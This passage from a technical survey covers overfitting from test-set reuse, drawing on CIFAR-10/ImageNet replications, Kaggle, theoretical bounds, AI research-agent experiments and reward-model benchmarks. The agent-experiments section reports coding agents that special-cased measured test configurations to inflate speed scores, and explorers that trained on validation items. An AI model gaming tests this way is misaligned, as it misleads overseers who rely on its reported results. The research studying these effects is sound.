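If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the quantity in the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. ResNet-110's drop from 93.5% to 85.2% corresponds to a fall of 0.47. Applying the same fall to the other CIFAR-10 models in the table predicts new scores of 92.3% for Shake-Shake (measured 93.0%), 95.3% for PyramidNet (measured 95.5%) and 69.0% for random features (measured 67.9%). A single shift in difficulty therefore accounts for most of the steep slope. The recent, heavily tuned models did not fall below these predictions, which is better evidence against adaptive overfitting than the slope is.

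The same calculation is slightly less reassuring for ImageNet. Based on AlexNet's drop, it predicts 73.7% accuracy for PNASNet, which scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point shortfall could come from adaptive overfitting, sampling noise, or more varied difficulty among the new images.

Recht and colleagues also point out that the slopes can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. AlexNet's results suggest that such overfitting explains little of the drop. Its designers developed it on ImageNet's 2010 data, so the 2012 images that later became the standard test may not have influenced its design at all, as Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. AlexNet still lost 12.5 points on the new images, more than PNASNet, which appeared after years of work on the 2012 set.

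The other finding comes from cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the existing data each time. Recht and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts. They trained models on four parts plus the original test set, tested them on the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. If years of selection had inflated scores on the original test set, accuracy on the held-out parts should have been lower than on that set. For three models, it ranged from 0.1 points lower to 0.8 points higher. A similar experiment with one ImageNet model changed its top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among its top five guesses) by about 0.1 points, although the same model lost almost 8 points on the rebuilt test set. The check isn't perfect, because developers also tune settings to fit the training images well, and the ImageNet training images came from more varied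 sources. But it suggests that the selection gap for these models was well below one point.

### Errors in the replication itself

The main objection to this kind of study is that a rebuilt test set never comes from exactly the same population as the original. Recht and colleagues measured how much this can matter by building three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the original selection frequencies, and by 3.2 points on the set limited to images that at least 70% of the workers had selected. It rose by 2.1 points on the set made up of the ten most frequently selected images in each class. The average result therefore varied by about 14 points, although all three sets contained correctly labeled photographs.

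Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found an error in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, and the Flickr pool contained more poor images than ImageNet, which its creators had already filtered. If eight out of ten workers selected a Flickr image and an ImageNet image, the Flickr image was therefore more likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky result, which is the winner's curse again. In a simple version of their model, matching with ten workers per image produces a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered pool.

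Engstrom and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. They repeated the matching with five workers' votes instead of ten, which should make the error worse, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. They also had 40 new workers judge each image. In the original study, the average selection frequency was 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones, but the new workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise.

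The team then estimated how the models would have done on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Using the 40 new judgments without correcting for noise reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty workers still give a noisy estimate, and a standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller model of the noise reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining drop was due to adaptive overfitting and how much to other differences between the images. They expected further bias in the replication to explain some of it, for instance because some workers select more images than others regardless of content.

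The reanalysis leaves a much smaller accuracy drop for overfitting to explain, but it also weakens the evidence against overfitting. It lowers the slope of new-test accuracy against original-test accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that models improved faster on the new images than on the old ones. At the lower end of that range, 0.92, the 26-point gain from AlexNet to PNASNet on the original test would be about two points smaller on the new images. The corrected data therefore rule out heavy overfitting on ImageNet but not a selection gap of a point or two.

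Arora and Zhang argue that building a new test set can introduce systematic bias and is impossible for one-time events such as past stock prices. They instead calculate an upper limit on overfitting from the number of bits needed to describe a model to an expert who has never seen the test set. For one well-known ImageNet model, the limit is three to five points.

### Kaggle's built-in experiment

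Kaggle competitions avoid having to rebuild a test set because the organisers randomly divide one test set into a public and a private part. They release all the items without labels. Participants submit predictions for every item but see only their public scores until the competition ends. Since both parts come from the same population, the difference between a submission's public and private scores directly estimates its selection gap.

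Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In the four largest of these, which had between about 5,900 and 35,000 submissions, public and private scores were nearly equal across the whole range, so improvements in the public score came with similar improvements in the private one.

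The top 10% of submissions by public score, where both the winner's curse and adaptive overfitting should be strongest, showed more signs of overfitting. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, public scores in this group were about one point too high. In a speech recognition competition they were about a point too low, which overfitting can't explain. The other two competitions showed almost no difference.

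A statistical test gave similar results. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a difference as large as the one they observed. Differences too large for chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. But with tens or hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The test also treats each submission as having its own random split, although all submissions shared one.

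Overfitting in the insurance competition was far below the worst case. The competition had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test items. On a test of that size with two possible answers, a majority vote among that many random guessers would score about 20 points too high, whereas the top submissions scored about one point too high. The comparison is rough, partly because the submissions came from many separate teams, and each team could learn directly only from its own scores and the public leaderboard.

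Five of the 34 competitions had clearly inflated public scores:

| Competition | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | The public and private parts were not a simple random split |
| Brain recordings | About 4,000 test items, but from only seven people |
| Three smaller competitions | One had 90 public test items, and the others had 100 and 209 private ones |

Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers, not as examples of adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable for the robot competition, where the two parts differed from the start. The results from small test sets are harder to dismiss. Chance alone could produce a large difference, since a score of 80% on 90 items has a standard error of 4.2 points, but overfitting should also be worst on a small test. The competition with seven people illustrates how a test with thousands of items can behave like a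 much smaller one if the items come in related groups, as the pairs in an attack family do. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items, ten times as many as the example suite has, as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, though they note that a firm recommendation would need broader evidence.

The study also helps explain why Kaggle had a reputation for overfitting. Participants often saw large changes between the public and private rankings. But when hundreds of submissions have almost the same score, small random differences can move a team many places without any overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores rather than changes in rank. Later accounts sometimes miss the distinction between the two. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), for example, says the Kaggle study showed that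 public scores predict the private ranking well.

### An experiment with 36,000 models

The replications and the Kaggle study had to infer overfitting from models that other people had already selected. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately produced overfitting under controlled conditions, using CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small artificial benchmark) and three language tasks. The language tasks were to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

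For each benchmark, they took eight model architectures and ran 30 searches with each. Every search went as follows:

1. Draw a training set at random from the available data, and divide the unused items evenly into a validation set and a test set.
2. Choose 30 configurations at random, varying settings such as the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Train a model with each configuration and score it on both sets.
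4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
5. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

Altogether this took 36,000 trained models and about 8,000 GPU-hours.

The difference in step 5 is the apparent benefit of tuning on the test set. On average, it equals the selection gap of the model chosen on the test set. The validation and test sets are interchangeable random halves, so choosing on either gives equally good models on average. Any average advantage in test score must therefore come from luck with the test items.

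The table gives the range of average gaps for the eight architectures. For comparison, the fourth column shows the average excess for the best of 30 equally good models with unrelated errors, calculated as for the example suite. The last column shows how often the two chosen models had the same test score, nearly always because they were the same model.

| Benchmark | Test items | Measured gap, in points | Best of 30 unrelated models, in points | Searches with no gap |
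|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.5 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 1.8 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 2.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3.7 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 4.2 | 26% |

The gap was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. It was around ten times larger on MRPC than on CIFAR-10, mainly because MRPC has far fewer test items. The gaps averaged between a quarter and a half of the figures for unrelated models. If reward-model candidates behaved similarly, the best of 30 on a suite of 1,000 pairs would score about 0.7 to 1.2 points too high.

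A check on CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000-image test set from the replication study, confirmed that the gains were due to luck. Models chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% on CIFAR-10.1 across the eight architectures, and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, so tuning on the test set had neither helped nor hurt. Choosing the models directly by their CIFAR-10.1 scores raised the average to 86.55%. This apparent gain of about 0.4 points is over three times the gain on the larger test set, as expected from the difference in size.

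Fregonara and colleagues consider the effect relatively benign because in 35 of the 40 combinations the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's score from one search to the next. A gap that small can still matter, since tuning on the test set, unlike random variation, can only raise a score. As they point out, comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate data will therefore favor the first.

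The result on rankings is stronger. On CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, the eight architectures ranked in the same order whichever set the researchers used for tuning. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, and the top architecture stayed the same on every benchmark. But these rankings compare averages over 30 searches in which every architecture had the same number of attempts. A developer usually runs one search, often with more effort on some options than others. The two architectures that swapped places on MRPC differed by 0.30 points on average, while single searches varied by about 1.3 points, so one search would often put such a pair in the wrong order.

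The experiment has other limits, most of which Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. Random search chooses all its configurations without seeing any results, so what they call adaptive overfitting is, in the terms used here, only the winner's curse. Methods that use earlier results to choose the next configuration, including manual tuning, could produce larger gaps. Each search also tried only 30 configurations. A follow-up with 100 configurations and 10,000 test items found no meaningful change, but it covered only one architecture on MNIST-1D. Each search started afresh, so the study couldn't measure any overfitting that builds up when people reuse the same test items over many searches.

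*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines related evidence from existing hyperparameter searches across several kinds of learning algorithm. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, the paper's term for overfitting caused by the search. Overtuning was much smaller when each configuration was scored with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single holdout set. This fits the other results, since averaging over many splits makes a score less dependent on one set of items.

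### Which test sets and searches the result covers

The evidence that reusing a test causes little overfitting is strongest for tests with at least 10,000 independent items. On tests of that size, years of public reuse and thousands of competition entries seem to have inflated scores by no more than a point or two, and often by much less. This was true even though the labels of the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set are public, so researchers could study every mistake. Similarities between the models probably helped limit the inflation, and the way researchers choose what to try next may have helped too.

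The studies cover two kinds of search well: gradual improvement by many separate teams, and random search with a few dozen configurations. They provide much less evidence about a single team or automated program that queries a small test hundreds of times and uses each result to plan the next attempt. Hu and Tang's instruction-rewriting loops are closer to that situation, and the inflation was severe when the reused set was very small.

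The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests measure each model's accuracy to within about one point, which is precise enough to confirm progress of 10 or 20 points over several years. But a developer choosing between reward-model checkpoints often has to judge differences of a point or less. Even the mild inflation on MRPC, from 30 random configurations and 750 test items, is as large as those differences.

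## Why ordinary model selection overfits less than the worst case

Years of reuse inflated scores on the large image tests by no more than a point or two, yet the worst-case theory allows a 59-point error after 100 adaptive queries on a suite of 1,000 pairs. Ordinary developers are more limited than the theory assumes, and researchers have proposed several precise explanations of how. These explanations are compatible, and Mania, Miller and colleagues suggest in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the full answer is probably a combination. One explanation is that having many possible answers protects against overfitting, but this offers little protection for preference pairs, which have only two.

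### Similar models share their luck

Mania and colleagues define the similarity of two models as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a new item. If one reward model is right and the other is wrong on 5% of response pairs, their similarity is 0.95.

Suppose that any two of 100 equally good checkpoints disagree in this sense on 50 of the 1,000 pairs. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then √50 / 1000, or 0.71 points. Each checkpoint contributes its own luck to that difference, so the individual part has a standard deviation of 0.71 / √2, or 0.5 points. The best of 100 benefits on average from 2.51 standard deviations of it:

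2.51 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

If the checkpoints' errors were unrelated, the excess would be 3.2 points. The excess is proportional to the square root of the number of pairs on which the checkpoints disagree, so it halves when they disagree on a quarter as many.

The rest of the luck shifts the scores of all 100 checkpoints by the same amount, typically about 1.2 points up or down. This shift averages out to zero over many suites, but the winner's score on any one suite still includes it.

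The general theorem covers k candidates fixed in advance and uses a small set of reference models, called a similarity cover. Every candidate must have a similarity of at least η to a reference model that is no less accurate, and to one that is no more accurate. If the smallest such set has N members,

chance that any of the k scores is off by ε or more ≤ 2N exp(−nε²/2) + 2k exp(−(nε/4) ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

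The first term covers errors in the reference models' scores. The second covers the candidates' differences from the reference models, and it shrinks quickly as η approaches 1. Adding many near-copies of a model therefore increases overfitting much less than adding the same number of unrelated models.

Mania and colleagues measured similarity among 66 ImageNet models. The average was 85%, compared with 62% for models of the same accuracy with unrelated errors. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. Models from a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10 were also far more similar than they would be by chance, as were models from an automated search for network designs, which responds to earlier results. Twenty randomly chosen configurations from the automated search averaged 96.8% accuracy and 97.5% similarity, compared with about 93.8% similarity if their errors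 were unrelated.

By the square-root rule, these levels of similarity would reduce the winner's curse by a little over a third, which is a substantial part of the explanation but not all of it. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, the gaps averaged between a quarter and a half of the figures for unrelated models, so their candidates must have been even more similar or have differed in quality, and probably both.

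Similarity between models strengthens the formal guarantee by an amount that depends on how much a developer is willing to assume. Under the ordinary union bound, a developer can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the chance of any score being off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for pairwise similarity multiplies that number by four. Mania and colleagues reach 100 million by assuming that every model is right on the easy images and that the models' mistakes on the others are unrelated. They acknowledge that real models violate this assumption, but expect the violation to make overfitting less likely. Arora and Zhang object that the assumption is difficult to verify.

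On a small suite, the theorem doesn't improve on the simpler bound that ignores similarity. For the 100 checkpoints above, with a similarity of 0.95, the theorem's formula gives a limit of 9.4 points at 95% confidence, while the simpler bound gives 6.4. Mania and colleagues got their improvements on ImageNet by computing the probabilities numerically instead of using the formula.

Their extension to adaptive choices is even weaker, because it applies to every candidate that a developer might have trained. In one version, for 100 queries on 1,000 pairs, each candidate must be about 99.94% similar to some member of a limited set of reference models, and the bound is still 54 points. Nobody can check this similarity for models that were never trained. Similarity therefore explains why picking the best of a batch does little harm, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why using one batch's results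 to shape the next does little harm.

### Developers with limited memory

The majority-vote attack works because the final model gives equal weight to the results of all the earlier queries. People rarely search this way. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) use ideas from control theory to model more realistic analysts, whose reactions to past answers are limited. One restriction represents recency bias, in which the analyst can't make arbitrary use of old information. Another represents what they describe as anchoring bias, a tendency to give the earliest information more weight. Each restriction has a parameter that sets its strength. As this parameter changes, the error bound moves smoothly from the one for candidates fixed in advance to the best known bound for fully adaptive analysts.

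A cruder restriction shows why memory matters. Suppose the developer's next candidate depends only on the last m suite scores and on how many candidates came before it. There are then at most 1,001^m possible candidates at each step, and at most 100 × 1,001^m over 100 steps. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give these limits for 1,000 pairs at 95% confidence:

| Earlier scores that can affect the next candidate | Error limit after 100 queries |
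|---|---|
| None | 6.4 points |
| The last one | 8.7 points |
| The last two | 10.5 points |
| The last ten | 19.7 points |
| All of them | 59 points |

The same limits apply to a developer who responds only to the first m scores and then follows a fixed plan, an extreme form of anchoring. Either restriction also weakens the majority vote, because a developer who can use only ten scores can combine only ten guessers. The vote then reaches 53% on the suite instead of 60%.

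Zrnic and Hardt show that the restrictions cover gradient descent in various settings, which they offer as evidence that the restrictions are natural. Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks, and it overfits much less than its many adaptive steps might suggest. But this result about an algorithm doesn't show that the restrictions also describe the people who choose which models to train. Arora and Zhang call the short-memory explanation an interesting hypothesis about researchers that is "ultimately untestable". They add that it doesn't tell anyone how to avoid or recognise overfitting.

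The explanation has another difficulty when applied to reward models, because a team's files retain the effects of earlier scores that its members have forgotten. Suppose the team adopts a data mix in the first round because of a lucky score and builds on it for nine more rounds. The tenth candidate still reflects that first score, even if nobody remembers it. A developer who thinks only about the latest result can therefore accumulate ten rounds of luck, and the second row of the table would be falsely reassuring.

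### Recipes that fit in a few words

Arora and Zhang make no assumption about how developers think. They ask how much information it takes to describe the model that comes out of the search. With b bits it is possible to describe at most 2^b models of a given description length, so at 95% confidence the union bound gives

ε = √(ln(2 × 2^b / 0.05) / (2n)).

In the earlier example of ten possible changes to the training data, it takes 10 bits to record which ones the developer kept. The limit for 1,000 pairs is then 7.3 points, but combining all the changes that raised the score produced an actual excess of 2.5 points. A limit of 10 points would allow about 23 bits.

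A large neural network has too many parameters to describe directly in a short space, so Arora and Zhang count the bits in a recipe from which an expert referee could train an equivalent model. The referee starts from different random parameters, so the recipe doesn't need to list any, and it only has to work for most random starts. The referee may know everything known when the test set was created, which keeps the description short, but nothing discovered since, so that the description stays independent of the test set. Arora and Zhang compare the referee to Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in an American story.

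The condition matters because test results influence which techniques become popular. The referee would understand an instruction to train with momentum, an old optimization technique, but would need a full explanation of batch normalization, because researchers invented it after ImageNet appeared and may have adopted it for the higher ImageNet scores it produced.

Arora and Zhang count between 426 and 1,032 bits in their description of the image classifier ResNet-152, depending on how they convert English into bits and whether the referee may know about AlexNet. The model's top five guesses missed the right class on 4.49% of the test images, and the upper bound on the true rate is 7.4% to 9.5%. For DenseNet-264, the measured rate is 5.29% and the upper bound is 8.1% to 10.4%.

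Those limits are informative because ImageNet has 50,000 test images. On 1,000 pairs, 426 bits would give a limit of about 39 points. The method could help with a small suite only if the developer described each candidate as a small change to a recipe fixed before the suite existed. If the suite had already influenced the recipe, the shorter description would not lower the limit.

### Testing the idea on AI research agents

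Arora and Zhang had to imagine their referee, but a developer can start a fresh copy of a language model that knows nothing about an earlier search. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this to test the description-length explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, published in June 2026. Each part of the experiment used a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

1. An explorer repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and received its score on a hidden validation set, for up to several hundred rounds.
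2. Each time the explorer set a new record, a compressor read the log and wrote a recipe of at most 64 tokens, and another of at most 32. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. A reproducer received one recipe and the training data, but no validation results and none of the explorer's code. It trained a model from them.

The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying artificial gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying CIFAR-10 images, classifying ImageNet images, generating images, modelling text and training a reward model. Seven had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 items, and the text-modelling task had a validation set of five million tokens.

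The reproducers matched the explorers on 38 of 41 records, with either length of recipe. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the recipes left out important details. In the text task, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, but a 16-token recipe was enough to preserve the result. Performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, when the recipe no longer included the batch size and two other settings. The researchers also tried blank recipes on six tasks. These produced models about as good as the explorer's first attempt, so the recipes carried useful information.

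The formal guarantee for these recipes is loose. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, a 32-token recipe gives an error limit of 19 points with 5,000 items and 42 points with 1,000. Bertran, Roth and Wu note that real recipes come from a much smaller set of phrases, but leave a sharper bound to future work. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

The test for a match is also loose. A reproducer passed if its validation result was within 5% of the explorer's in relative terms, so if the explorer's model had 80% accuracy, a reproduction with 76% would pass. Almost all the selection gaps in the replications and in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment were smaller than this tolerance. Separate holdout sets that the agents never saw provide better evidence. The explorers' results on these sets closely followed their validation results in all eight tasks.

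Bertran, Roth and Wu also checked whether the test could fail. They told explorers to maximize only the validation score, let them read the validation items, and on some tasks shrank the validation set or added label noise. The validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 records. Reproducers with 128-token recipes failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 records, but at only 6 of the other 64.

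The experiment confirms that the method detects blatant overfitting. But the agents mostly got their high scores by training on the validation items, which is contamination. A developer who sees only scores would overfit more gradually, and the experiment doesn't show that a short recipe would detect an excess of one or two points.

The agents may also not be independent of the tests. Claude learned from text written long after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared, so it knows which techniques did well on them and is a poor stand-in for Rip van Winkle. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge a related risk, that the model may have memorised some of the validation data, but point out that the explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model. They suggest using newly collected datasets.

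### The reward-model result

For the reward-model task, the explorer started from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments about helpful and harmless responses. The validation and holdout sets each had 5,000 pairs. The score was the Bradley–Terry loss, where lower is better. All four of the explorer's records passed the reproduction test, with both 64-token and 32-token recipes.

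At least one of those passes is weak evidence. The explorer's first record had a holdout loss of 0.672. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, which is only 3% worse and would normally count as a match. The later records are better evidence because blank recipes did not come close to matching them.

The result makes it plausible that good training recipes for reward models are short, as they are for image classifiers. However, the experiment used one small model and ordinary preference pairs, none of which were included to exploit a known weakness. Its validation set was also five times the size of the example suite.

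### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, Bertran, Roth and Wu told the explorer after each query only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder also shows a rounded score. On all eight tasks, including the reward model, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout sets as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The researchers infer that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, so knowing which one won was enough.

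One-bit feedback also gives a much tighter guarantee than full scores. Suppose the developer fixes a maximum of 50 queries and seven improvements in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement. To know everything the explorer saw up to improvement number j, it is enough to know when the other j − 1 improvements happened among the remaining 49 queries. For the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possibilities, compared with 1,001⁵⁰ for exact scores. If N_j is the number of possibilities and the 5% failure probability is shared equally among the seven improvements,

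ε_j = √(ln(2N_j / (0.05/7)) / (2n)).

| Improvement | Possible histories | Limit with 5,000 items | Limit with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 8.8 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 10.5 points |

All seven limits hold at once with 95% confidence. A version of the bound for results scored as right or wrong is tighter when accuracy is well above 50%. For a reward model that scores 80% on 1,000 pairs, this version limits the overstatement to 4.5 points at the first improvement and 9.2 points at the seventh.

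On the five classification tasks, Bertran, Roth and Wu used this tighter version to limit the difference between validation and holdout accuracy to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences were between 0.0 and 1.9 points. The ranges around the best models' scores didn't overlap with those around earlier models' scores, so the best models were clearly better. On 1,000 pairs, the seventh record would have to beat the first by about 16 points before the simpler limits ruled out luck. The guarantee doesn't apply to the reward-model task, since the Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit, but it would apply if a team counted correctly ranked pairs instead.

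Additional queries raise the limit only slightly as long as improvements remain rare. With 200 queries and at most seven improvements, the final limit for 1,000 pairs rises from 10.5 to 12.4 points. That is a respectable guarantee for so much reuse, but it is still several times the difference between typical candidates.

### Gaps in automated search

Results from other studies of automated research are more mixed. Developers of AI research agents had reported that long searches overfit, with test results worsening as validation scores kept rising. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this decline on 30 Kaggle competitions and looked for its cause. In the version that declined, the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the improved version, the researchers fixed one split in advance, hid its labels and calculated the scores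 themselves. They chose the final model using a third set that played no part in the search.

With the fixed split, test results kept improving for all 72 hours. The change raised the agents' average position on the Kaggle leaderboards by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and by 18.4 after 72. Choosing the final model on the set that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the unseen set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, from lucky splits and scoring bugs, caused the earlier decline, rather than overfitting. They don't rule out overfitting in longer searches.

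Model similarity helps to explain the result. When similar candidates are scored on the same split, an easy split tends to raise all their scores together. When each candidate has its own random split, the best score is more likely to come from a candidate whose split was easy. A reward-model team that drew a new sample of pairs for every checkpoint would similarly make its rankings noisier.

The final choices were still about 4 percentile points worse than those of an "oracle" that picked models by their test scores. Part of that difference comes from the winner's curse, because the oracle's models were selected and scored on the same test items.

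In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between validation and test results. They ran six agents three times on each of 18 machine-learning research tasks, with 100 steps per run, and tested only the version with the best validation result. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's metric, test improvement averaged 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the agent, and the difference between validation and test improvement averaged 0.025 to 0.045.

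That difference is 13% to 30% of each agent's improvement, which is too much to ignore, but it doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. Zou and colleagues averaged the absolute difference, so random variation alone would make it positive, and any shift between the validation and test data would add to it. Runs with larger improvements did not have significantly larger gaps.

The most worrying results come from *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026). Three language models wrote programs for graphics processors, and a simple loop kept each new version that ran faster than the last on a few listed configurations. Gallego then tested the winners on a configuration the loop had never used. Of the 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting version on the listed configurations, 16 did not keep their gain on the new one.

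Gallego examined all 16. Nine programs treated the measured configurations specially, which Gallego calls fingerprinting, though nobody had asked the models to exploit the tests. One of the nine had a fast path for polynomials of degree two, the only degree in the listed tests. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on those tests but 0.90 times as fast on the new configuration. Two other programs gave wrong results on the new configuration, three relied on strategies that suited only the measured data, and two had reached the limits of the hardware.

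Most of this is a shift gap, because the new configurations differed in kind from the listed ones. Repeating the original tests would have confirmed the speed gains. But the study exposes a weakness in the description-length argument. The special case for degree two takes only a few characters to write, so a recipe can be very short and still depend on how a test was built. A short description protects against fitting the accidents of a random sample, but not against fitting a pattern that runs through the whole test and is absent in use.

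Gallego also proves that one bit of feedback per comparison can inflate a score by the order of √(k/n) after k comparisons if programs can recognise individual test items, so one-bit feedback is not safe in itself. The limits in the table stay moderate because they allow only a few improvements.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (September 2026) tested directly whether reusing validation items makes the final product worse. Coding agents wrote programs to play a computer game and checked them on a set of random seeds, each producing one fixed version of the game. Partway through a session, the researchers split it into two identical branches. One kept the same seeds and the other received new ones.

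With Claude Fable 5, the branch with new seeds produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished, out of twelve that started. Its average advantage on a hidden test was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear benefit. Most of Opus 5's programs already had nearly perfect scores when the sessions split, and some of Sonnet 5's branches never used the validation tool.

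## Evidence from reward-model benchmarks

Reward-model developers have reused the same few public benchmarks since 2024, so overfitting has had time to build up. But nobody seems to have rebuilt one of these benchmarks by following its original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. Researchers have instead compared scores across benchmarks, or compared benchmark scores with the quality of policies trained with the reward models. If a high score doesn't predict either of these, the cause could be a selection gap, a shift gap or contamination. The benchmark could also be measuring the wrong thing, since a reward model may rank pairs well and still produce a poor policy when used for training.

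### Benchmarks that disagree

When Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2, they compared scores on the old and new versions, both for outside models and for ones they had trained themselves. The two scores agreed less closely for the outside models. Malik and colleagues read this as possible "metric capture", meaning that outside developers had fitted their models to the first RewardBench in particular.

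Part of the difference may come from which models were trained for the study. For 17 of those models, the correlation between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 was 0.97. Three of the 17 were very weak, and the worst scored 21.9 on RewardBench and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Any two sensible tests would agree that such a model is weak. Leaving out those three lowers the correlation to 0.90. Outside models on a leaderboard mostly score well, so their scores on the two benchmarks should agree less closely even without metric capture.

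A more specific clue comes from comparing two of the 17 models, which have the same base model, learning rate and number of passes through the data. One was trained only on the preference data that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled and tested on RewardBench (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). The other was also trained on a second collection, the Tulu mix.

| Measure | Skywork data only | Skywork and Tulu data |
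|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-16 sampling | 49.2 | 53.8 |
| Policy after reinforcement learning | 58.5 | 60.4 |

A developer choosing between these models by RewardBench score would have picked the one that did worse on everything else. However, this is a single pair of models, and the 1.2-point difference on RewardBench could be chance. The second model also has an advantage in the last two rows, because they use policies from the Tulu family.

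The pattern, if real, could arise without a selection gap. Training data that suits RewardBench would probably help just as much on new pairs made by the same procedure. The suite score would then match accuracy on the population of such pairs, and the problem would be that this population differs from what developers care about.

The same difficulty affects a larger comparison. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues scored 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. RewardBench scores correlated positively with the others overall, but as they rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay about the same. The table shows some of the models they list, including two general-purpose language models used as judges. The last column averages six newer benchmarks.

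| Model | RewardBench | Newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 84.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |

Luck in picking the winner can't explain much of this rise. The best models' RewardBench scores have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The leaderboard had 166 reward models in 2025. If they had all been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been about 1.3 points too high on average. Even if developers had privately tested 10,000 such models, it would have been only 1.9 points too high. Adaptive choices could add more, but a rise of ten points or more must come mostly from contamination or from real improvement on the kinds of items in RewardBench.

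The 31 models also provide less evidence than 31 independent models would. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. If that data happened to suit RewardBench, many models would show the same advantage.

Some disagreements between benchmarks clearly arise because they cover different things. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compares RewardBench scores with results on tests of social judgment for 24 models. RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions that have agreed answers, but −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. With 24 models, −0.37 is not quite distinguishable from zero, so it is safer to conclude only that RewardBench did not predict this behavior. RewardBench hardly tests for gender stereotyping, so there is no reason to expect its scores to predict it.

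### Benchmark scores and trained policies

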